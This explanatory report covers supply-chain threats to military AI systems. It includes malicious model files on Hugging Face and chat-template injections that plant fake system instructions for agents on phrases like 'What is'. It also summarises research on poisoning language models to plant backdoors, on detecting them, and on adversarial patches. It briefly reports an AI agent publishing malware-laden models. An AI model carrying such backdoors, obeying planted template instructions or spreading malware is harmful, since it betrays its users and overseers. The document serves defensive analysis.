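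The concern is that somebody might ask in future. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, said that Malinochkin might be "totally fine" but was subject to Russian law, and that the Kremlin can force companies to act for it. Barnes has an interest in the matter because he is president of an investment firm that has invested in Hunted Labs. The argument that Russia could exploit fast-glob is still reasonable, but there is no evidence that it has tried.

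Smith also argued that relying on a sole maintainer is extremely risky wherever that person lives. If one person can publish a release alone, an attacker needs only to coerce that person or steal their credentials. Transferring fast-glob to a single American maintainer would reduce the risk of Russian coercion but not the risk of stolen credentials. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would reduce both risks, provided that no one could turn off that requirement from a single account, as the attacker did at LiteLLM.

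A month before the fast-glob report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department not to buy software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence" that puts its missions at risk. The order is hard to apply to open-source code, whose contributors may live anywhere and not use their real names. In 2024 someone using the false name Jia Tan tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a file-compression tool that comes with several versions of Linux, and anyone checking the contributor's nationality would have had only that name to work from.

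### The Army's memo on NGC2

The Army's own review of NGC2 found more basic problems. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and the official responsible for authorising the prototype, described them in an internal memo on 5 September 2025. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 issues that still needed assessment.

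In the memo, Chiulli also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Chiulli wrote that the Army had to treat the platform as very high risk because an enemy might gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

The figures for the three applications probably overstate how many flaws an attacker could use, since code scanners often raise false alarms and nobody had yet sorted through the results. The 25 high-severity flaws are more worrying because Iron Bank's limit is four, although the two processes may not count flaws in the same way. Because access was unrestricted, a poisoned library in one application might also have been able to read data from all the others, and because logs were missing, investigators would have had no record of what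 it took.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had turned on existing Lattice features that the first prototype didn't use, and accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This is consistent with the memo, which placed the code flaws in other companies' applications. Luckey's answer could account for the access controls and the logs, but turning on features in Lattice wouldn't fix the flaws in those applications.

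Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for finding and fixing weaknesses. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reports that about a month later Garciga thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said officials should have raised the problems in conversation. A conversation may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but a written record helps the next official who has to decide whether to accept the risk, especially in a system whose parts change so often.

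According to Chiulli, the Army could not see what users were doing in September 2025. By August 2026 it had added more checks. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of command and control, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The Army also said it had kept out vendors that could not meet its security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated whether an attacker had compromised it.

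The evidence for these improvements comes mainly from officials' statements, and there are no public figures for the flaws that remain. GAO reports that after an exercise in early 2026, the Army's own evaluators left for future tests both a review of NGC2's vulnerabilities and an assessment of how well it would survive new threats. In July the Army announced that prototyping was over and that wider delivery would begin with I Corps headquarters (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). It tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

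The Army has also chosen Lattice as the basis of the common data layer, through which applications share information. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that this includes the 25th Infantry Division, where Lockheed Martin had been testing its own system. One data layer is easier to inspect and patch than two, but a malicious update to it could now affect both divisions, and later the rest of the force.

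### What an air gap stops

An air gap would have defeated most of the malware in the 2026 library attacks. On an isolated network, the LiteLLM and Agent Framework malware could still have collected passwords but not sent them to the attackers. The background program in LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have tried to reach its server every hour and failed.

An air gap also blocks malware that must download other software to run. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign called Miasma, involving Red Hat packages on npm. When a developer installed one of the packages, a script unpacked itself and downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which it needed to start the main malware. Without an internet connection, the download would have failed. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-14177* (2026), another malicious npm package, which imitated fast-glob's name, altered the file that lists who may log in to a computer.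 An attacker can't use that change without a way to connect to the machine.

Malware that doesn't need a connection can work just as well behind an air gap. Suppose the contractor trains the invented drone's detector on an isolated network but uses a tampered image-loading library. The library could do nothing except change the labels on a small fraction of the tanks during training. The contractor would then test the detector, sign it and carry it across the gap in the approved way. A tampered mapping library in the command system could also work correctly until a certain date and then move some of the symbols by a few hundred metres.

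Such code would have to recognise its target, or act on every system that installed it and risk discovery. Criminals already write malware that makes simple checks. The Miasma malware stopped if the computer had certain regional settings, and its operators could limit it to build servers. A state's code could instead check for a file name or a piece of equipment found only on a military network. The state would need to know something about that network first, could not easily test the code there, and might never find out whether the attack had worked.

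Armed forces control what passes between separate networks with devices called cross-domain solutions, which are themselves targets. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, stressed the importance of these devices surviving attack in its 2023 annual report. They can check a file's type, signature and contents, but a malicious update with a valid signature looks much like a clean one. Commercial AI will add to the traffic, since, according to Lawfare, Hegseth has promised to put the world's leading AI models on every classified network.

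Slow transfers give some protection against short-lived attacks. Suppose an isolated network imports the newest version of every package once every 30 days, at a random moment. The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March were available on PyPI for at most 152 of the 43,200 minutes in those 30 days, so the chance of importing one would have been about 0.35%. For torchtriton, which stayed up for about five days, the chance would have been about 17%. Malicious code that nobody noticed for two years, like the secret password in Juniper's equipment, would almost certainly have got in. Even after the public registry removed it, it would have stayed on the isolated network until someone imported a clean version.

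On the same schedule, a security fix would wait 15 days on average, not counting time for testing or deferred maintenance. This matters less than it would on the internet, because an outsider can't easily reach an unpatched server behind the air gap. But an insider, or malware that has already arrived with an update, could exploit the flaw during the delay. An isolated network therefore needs a fast route for urgent fixes, and its staff have to check those fixes in less time than they would like.

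Contractors also develop much of the software on machines connected to the internet, and an attacker who compromises one of those machines can alter the software before it is moved to an isolated network. NGC2 is hard to isolate because it has to connect scattered units through private 5G, satellites and other links.

No public case shows a poisoned AI library reaching a fielded weapon, but attackers have used other tampered software to target the offices of defence organisations. CERT-EU says the security firm Check Point reported in August 2026 that the North Korean group Lazarus had used fake job offers to deliver a tampered PDF viewer to defence organisations, including some in France and Germany. The lack of a public case involving a weapon is only weak evidence that no such attack has succeeded, since armed forces would probably classify one and sabotage can look like an ordinary fault.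 Still, the known attackers in the AI library cases mostly wanted credentials or free computing, which are easier to find in companies than in weapons.

### Chinese models in American products

A developer can also download a model as a shared component. An *open-weight* model is one whose maker publishes its weights, so anyone can run it on their own computers and train it further. Many of the best are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use these Chinese models. In a joint report that November, the two Republican chairmen compared the models to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that American carriers bought despite warnings. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

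The committees used three companies as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what they found:

- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to significant use, by which it meant spending at least $5,000 on running them. It told the committees that replacing one inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.
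- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

Chinese models also made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository for open models. That shows wide interest, but download counts are a poor measure of use for both models and software libraries.

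None of the three companies is mainly a defence contractor, so the report is better evidence about the American economy than about the armed forces. Flaws could still reach a military system through Cursor if a programmer at a contractor used it to write the code. The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects, and a prompt about defence software might do so. This could be a side effect of training rather than deliberate sabotage, but either could leave a flaw in the contractor's program.

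The US defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from using AI made by DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, and other AI linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research. Contractors may not use the banned AI either, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), and the law firm Freshfields reads this restriction as applying to their work on defence and intelligence contracts.

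The chairmen want to go further and bar Chinese models from all federal contract work, with few exceptions. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also call for a standard for recording where models come from and a bill of materials for AI. Without such records, a wider ban would be hard to enforce, because a company can retrain a downloaded model, rename it and sell it inside another product.

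The comparison with Huawei is less convincing for a model that a company runs itself. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The developer can't switch off or alter a downloaded copy, and an army could run that copy behind an air gap so that no data went back to China. But the developer may have trained hidden behaviour into the weights, which an air gap would not remove.

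## How can a model be tampered with before it is deployed?

An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file, which harms the computer that opens it much like other malware. An attacker can also change what the model has learned, for example so that a drone's detector overlooks certain tanks, without harming the computer that runs it. Defenders need to check for each attack separately, because a file that contains no code can still contain a sabotaged model.

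### Code in the model file

Python programmers have long saved models with a module called pickle, which can store almost any Python object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, Python carries out those instructions, which can include calling a function by name. These calls normally rebuild objects such as arrays of numbers, but an attacker can instead name a function that runs commands on the computer. Those commands run while the file is loading, before anyone has given the model any input.

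Scanners search pickle files for dangerous function calls, but they miss some. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. Two scanners found nothing wrong, and a third apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. The model the researchers examined looked like a trial of the technique.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. Each file has a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the weights themselves. According to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), the loader also rejects any file that the listed arrays don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't add a program at the end.

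But a model usually comes with other files. The security firm HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached Hugging Face's list of trending models in May 2026, with more than 200,000 downloads. The copy included a script that fetched a credential stealer for Windows. Because the malware was not in the weights, their format made no difference.

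A configuration file can also direct the loading software to Python code stored alongside the model. If the user has switched on a setting that trusts such code, the code runs before the software reads any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog found an AI agent publishing models of this kind in November. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account posted a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

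An attacker can also change a language model's *chat template*, a small program that combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the text the model reads. The template is normally a separate file with safetensors, but it is part of the model file in GGUF, a format people often use to run language models on their own computers. The software that runs GGUF models usually prevents a template from running commands on the computer, but a template can still add text that the user never sees.

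### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, a security researcher, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all in GGUF format. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the "2400+ victims" in the report's title is an upper limit.

Two accounts were responsible. One, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files never reads that far, so the models worked normally and nothing started the program. Then, on the day of the scan, the account rewrote both chat templates so that each model began every answer with a line of commands. A user who copied the line and ran it would unpack the hidden program, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer.

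The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives "What is" as an example of such a phrase, so almost any conversation could have triggered the instruction.

An air gap would have blocked both attacks, because the Windows program contacts its operator over the Tor network, as Faisal reports, and the agent's script had to come from the internet. The air gap would not stop a template containing an instruction for the command system's assistant to omit certain units from its summaries.

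Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. The true rate of attack is higher, because a scan on a single day misses repositories the site has already removed. Those include JFrog's 13 from two days earlier and the fake OpenAI model, which had about 80 times as many downloads as the five combined. Düzgün's tool also looks for hostile templates and hidden bytes, neither of which would reveal a backdoor in the weights.

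A much larger figure comes from the security company Protect AI, which examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3% (The Next Web, 2026). Most of these models are probably harmless, because an issue can be a function call that honest developers also use, but someone still has to check them.

Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's models by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one was still available that day from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads and its hash matched that of the malicious file. Disabling a model also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so an army needs to search its own computers for the hashes of known malicious files.

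Hostile templates are fairly easy to find, because anyone can read them. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which about 2,600 had distinct chat templates. A small team could read those templates, but nobody does because, according to Pillar, developers don't yet think of templates as code that affects security.

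### How training plants a backdoor

All these attackers left the model's learned behaviour unchanged. The evidence on learned backdoors comes from experiments, and the simplest ones use pictures. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the researchers added a trigger, a white square of three by three pixels, to the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to one chosen class. They then tested the trained model on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the square.

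*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. An effective backdoor scores high on both.

This is possible because training rewards the model for fitting every example it sees. The model learns from the clean pictures to recognise tanks by their usual features, and from the poisoned ones that a white square means "lorry". These don't conflict, because the square never appears in the clean pictures. An ordinary test set contains no such squares either, so a buyer who measures only accuracy will see a normal score.

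Triggers can take many other forms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes backdoors that respond to a filter over the whole picture or to an everyday object such as a red car. If the trigger is an everyday object, the attacker only has to mislabel pictures that contain it, not edit them. In clean-label attacks, every poisoned picture has a correct label and looks normal.

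More natural triggers may be less reliable. Reese and colleagues reproduce the results for an image classifier that the organisers of a 2024 competition trained with 16 backdoors. Stickers such as a smiley face or a green star worked on 92 to 98% of pictures, and textures such as jaguar fur on 82 to 100%. Ordinary objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, worked on only 18 to 43%.

The trigger's reliability matters to someone hiding a tank from a drone, because the drone takes many pictures. If each frame were an independent try, a trigger that worked 98% of the time would have about an 82% chance of hiding the tank in all ten of ten frames, while one that worked 40% of the time would have about a 0.01% chance. Real frames resemble each other, so the weaker trigger would do better than that, but the attacker would still want a very reliable one. A painted pattern also changes in size, angle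 and brightness as the drone moves, whereas the white square in the experiment always covered the same nine pixels. Unless the attacker's poisoned pictures include this variation, the backdoor will probably work less often in the field than in the laboratory.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Earlier poisoning experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, but for a large model even 0.1% is an enormous amount to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

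The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

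The researchers had each model continue unfamiliar texts with and without the trigger, then compared the *perplexity* of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

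One person could write 250 documents. But gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and Souly and colleagues measured it right after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they state that they had not shown a complete attack. Their largest model was also small by 2026 standards.

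In the most important follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour by trying to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then trained each one further on clean data in three stages. One of their triggers was a file path containing the word "anthropic". An attacker wouldn't need to plant such a trigger, because it would already be on the target's computers. If the target were an army, the name of a unit or a weapons programme might serve the same purpose.

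When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command for 50.9% of the requests that contained the path on a single try, and for 92.7% when it had 32 tries at each. The models almost never produced the command without a trigger. On standard tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

But that 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs. *SilentCall* (2026) tested whether *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, could make an agent secretly use one of its tools. The table compares the three experiments.

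| Hidden behaviour | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | Failed |
| Write gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Run an attacker's command | Pretraining | 250 | 0% of requests |
| Run an attacker's command | Pretraining | 2,500 | 0 to 1.4% of requests |
| Run an attacker's command | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 2.1 to 92.7% of requests, depending on trigger and model size |
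| Secretly use a tool | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 | Never took hold |
| Secretly use a tool | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 or more | Often took hold |

The number of poisoned documents needed seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on how much clean training follows, so we cannot assume that 250 are enough for any behaviour. The evidence that mixing in clean data offers little protection is fairly strong. In *SilentCall*, 750 poisoned examples were the minimum even when they made up 49% of the data. Souly and colleagues likewise found that raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

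The pretraining results for agents are less clear on this point. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 poisoned documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. A 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command on 20.8% of requests, but a 4-billion-parameter model that had seen more clean text did so on only 0.8%. Each figure comes from one training run, and their results varied a lot between runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

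An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 0.13% of comments planted on web pages would end up in the training text. At that rate, an attacker who wanted to insert 250 poisoned documents would need about 190,000 comments, which automated software could post. Inserting half a million documents would take about 385 million comments, which somebody would surely notice.

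Fine-tuning data may be a better target. An army that adapts a language model to its own work might use only a few thousand examples, written by staff or contractors, and one dishonest contractor could supply a thousand of them.

### Searching the data for poison

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 200 of the drone contractor's 20,000 training pictures. An auditor who checks 500 at random would expect to see about five of the poisoned pictures, and would have about a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one. A tank labelled "lorry" is easy to spot, but the auditor could miss a correctly labelled tank with a slightly odd texture. If the auditor recognised only one in ten of the poisoned pictures they saw, the chance of catching the attack would fall to about 39%.

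The same kind of check is nearly useless for a large language model. If 250 documents among 100 million are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 97.5% chance of including none of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to read about 1.2 million documents, which would take one person around ten years at a minute each.

Software can read all 100 million documents. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly removes 0.1% of the clean ones. It would discard 100,000 clean documents, which hardly matters, and leave 25 poisoned ones, well below the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment. To get the same number past the filter as without it, an attacker would have to plant ten times as many. If the attacker can easily do that, Hu and colleagues are right to argue that filters need to catch almost everything, since so little poison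 is needed.

A good filter is hard to build because poisoned documents can look like ordinary text. A filter can easily pick out several hundred random tokens, but the poisoned documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues were written in ordinary prose, resembled technical notes and manuals, and stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact. Documents that showed an agent responding to the trigger, which would be more conspicuous, were much less effective.

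Records of where data came from help where inspection fails. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired address can change the picture after the collection's makers have approved it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million pictures, this way. A hash of each picture, recorded when the makers chose it, would expose the change. If the contractor also records who supplied and labelled each picture, it can remove everything from a labelling firm that turns out to be compromised. Neither record helps if a picture was already poisoned when it arrived and nobody suspects its supplier.

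### Changing the weights or the training process

An attacker who can edit the model file doesn't need the training data. Reese and colleagues describe an early attack whose inventors generated artificial training examples from a finished network. They designed a trigger that strongly activated certain parts of the network, then briefly retrained it to connect the trigger to the answer they wanted. Other researchers have put backdoors in the *architecture*, the plan of how a network's parts connect. Retraining changes the weights but not the architecture, so it may not remove such a backdoor.

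A tampered library could also interfere with training. Training software uses random numbers to set the starting weights, choose the order of the examples and vary the pictures by cropping or recolouring them. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reviews attacks in which someone controls these numbers. An attacker who chooses how the pictures vary can plant a backdoor without reducing accuracy, even though every picture in the data set is clean, so an auditor who checked all 20,000 of the drone contractor's pictures would find nothing wrong. Prabhu and colleagues built a tool that replaces insecure random functions with ones that meet set rules, though it makes the software moderately slower.

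### Testing a finished model

Armed forces often buy a model without seeing its training data. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2019 to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor from the finished model alone. NIST and other testers trained large sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs that had to tell them apart. The tests covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models and software for spotting malicious files.

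Two methods were best at detecting backdoors. In *weight analysis*, a program learns the statistical differences between the weights of known clean and known backdoored models. It is fast and works well for small models, but only if the tester has many similar models for comparison. In *trigger inversion*, a program searches for a small change that pushes the model towards the same answer on many different inputs. If an unusually small change makes the model classify nearly every vehicle as a lorry, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but remained more effective as models grew.

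The testers scored these programs by how well they ranked backdoored models above clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In a 2024 round on language models, the best programs from four teams scored 1.0. Reese and colleagues also call large language models an unsolved security crisis. The perfect scores don't contradict this, because the round tested only backdoors that used fixed phrases as triggers and worked more than 95% of the time. The programme did not test models with more than seven billion parameters.

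Less reliable backdoors were harder to detect in some cases. When the testers ran the four detection programs with perfect scores on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, the results varied widely and in the worst case fell roughly to the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering the typical drop was under 0.05. The finding is still a concern for the command system's assistant. Hiding a tank requires a trigger that works nearly every time, which gives a detection program more to find, but an attacker who needs an agent to run a command only once can use a trigger that usually fails.

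False alarms are the other problem, because the accidental patterns that clean models learn, such as a link between tanks and mud, can look like planted backdoors. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a program catches 95% of backdoors but also flags 5% of clean models. Only about one flagged model in 50 would then have a backdoor. A person can sometimes tell which ones do by looking at the trigger that the program recovered. In the 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify recovered triggers from a list of eight options. From one TrojAI team's pictures, 92% of them recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised elephant skin, which is worse than chance.

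### Backdoors that nobody can find

Better testing will not reveal some backdoors, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their main construction, the attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature made with the attacker's secret key. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can do this, although nobody has proved it.

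A tester who can examine the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The researchers' second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This construction applies only to certain learning methods that start from random features, which are simpler than the networks in a modern detector.

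The proof rules out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but many actual backdoors are easier to find. The signature method also suits the assistant better than a drone, because a signature depends on exact values in the input. A document sent to the assistant keeps every character, while a camera on a moving drone is unlikely to record a painted pattern that precisely.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the secret rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor from those examples, then a defender with equally many examples, each marked as trigger or not, can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't plant it. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters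 fit this argument.

Kaneko's result is about working out a backdoor's trigger rule, not discovering that the backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, and an army might not get its first one until the enemy uses it. But together the two results suggest that the strongest protection should go around the weights and the training process, since an attacker needs control of one or the other to plant a backdoor with the strength of cryptography. A contractor can also guard its training computers far more closely than it can guard the public web.

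### Signing and retraining

A contractor can sign a finished model so the army can check that nobody altered it on the way to the drone. As with software packages, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents were safe when the contractor signed them.

The signature also has to cover every file that affects the model's answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) reports that developers often sign or hash the weights but leave templates, scripts and configuration files unprotected. The researchers built a script and a configuration file that changed a model's output only when used together, and the attack worked on 15 models without altering their weights. Someone must supply a secret key when the system runs, so the attack best suits a dishonest developer or an insider. Signing the whole package as one unit would at least stop outsiders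 from changing any of its parts later.

If the army suspects a backdoor, it can train the model further on data it trusts, but this has had mixed results. Souly and colleagues taught one model to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger, then trained it further on clean text, which slowly weakened the backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that clean training at first made a backdoor stronger. For the file-path trigger, the attack success rate of their largest model rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after the first stage of clean training, probably because the model only learned to act as an agent during that stage. Reese and colleagues describe another experiment in which training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to hide it better. After testing several repair methods, they concluded that these can weaken a backdoor but that nobody can be sure it is gone.

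Retraining a tampered model from scratch is safer than repairing it. A contractor can discard the detector's weights and train a new detector on pictures with a known history, using a clean copy of the software. An army can't do this with a commercial language model because it has neither the training text nor the money to repeat the training. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what an agent can do and checking its commands before they run, which works even if no one finds the trigger.

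## How can an adversary mislead a model through its sensors?

An adversary can change what a sensor records, for example by painting a vehicle, laying a printed sheet on its roof or setting out metal reflectors that show up on radar. Unlike a backdoor trigger, which somebody must plant during training, an evasion attack exploits weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind. Researchers find these weaknesses easily when they can edit a picture on a computer, but they have had much less success with real vehicles seen from the air.

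### How a small change causes an error

Suppose x is a picture, stored as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The *loss* is a number that measures the model's error: low when the model is confident of the right answer, high when it is confident of a wrong one. The attacker looks for a change d that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L is the loss, ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is its limit. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value. If ε is 8, no value on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 8, and a person will hardly notice the difference. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer, such as "lorry", replaces y with that label and minimises the loss.

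An attacker can't try every d, but can use the model's weights to calculate the *gradient* of the loss, which shows whether slightly raising each pixel value would raise or lower the error. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

Tiny changes to a picture can greatly alter a detector's output because their effects can add up. Suppose a detector's score for "tank" were a weighted sum of the 1,228,800 values in a 640 by 640 colour picture, with every weight either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Moving each value up or down one step at random would typically shift the score by about 0.1, because most of the changes would cancel out. If an attacker chose every change to lower the score, it would fall by about 123. A real network is not a simple sum, but it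 often behaves much like one when the changes are this small.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient exactly. Without them, the attacker can train a *substitute model* for the same task and build the attack on that. The attack often fools the real model too, because models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar patterns.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 73% of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it with different amounts of information.

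| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate, so even the least informed attacker did serious damage. Keeping the data, design and weights secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the pictures in this collection are so alike that anyone can train a good substitute model. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 20%. An army whose detector was trained on unusual footage might gain more from secrecy. The attacker in this experiment could alter every pixel, which an enemy on the ground can't do.

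A simulator can make up for some of the knowledge an adversary lacks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how the first researchers to design a physical camouflage pattern for vehicles began by training a network to imitate both the simulator and the detector. They then searched for the pattern that this network was least able to detect.

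### What a printed pattern has to survive

A *patch* is a printed pattern that covers part of a scene. It can be as garish as the attacker likes, but the attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the drone will take. So instead of fitting the patch to one picture, the attacker looks for the pattern p that causes the largest average error over many pictures x and viewing conditions t:

maximise the average of L(f(x with p, as seen under t), y)

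The conditions include distance, angle, light and the effects of printing. Researchers call this method *expectation over transformation*.

A patch is less effective when it has to work under so many conditions. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs in a simulated city. The decals targeted detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and *segmentation models*, which label every pixel. When the researchers fitted a separate decal to each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks worked on the chosen segmentation model. A single printable decal for all vehicles and views worked on 42% of the same pictures.

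Printers can't reproduce every colour an attacker might want. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found the scanned colours about 46% less vivid on average. Yet restricting a decal to printable colours made it more effective against three of six standard segmentation models.

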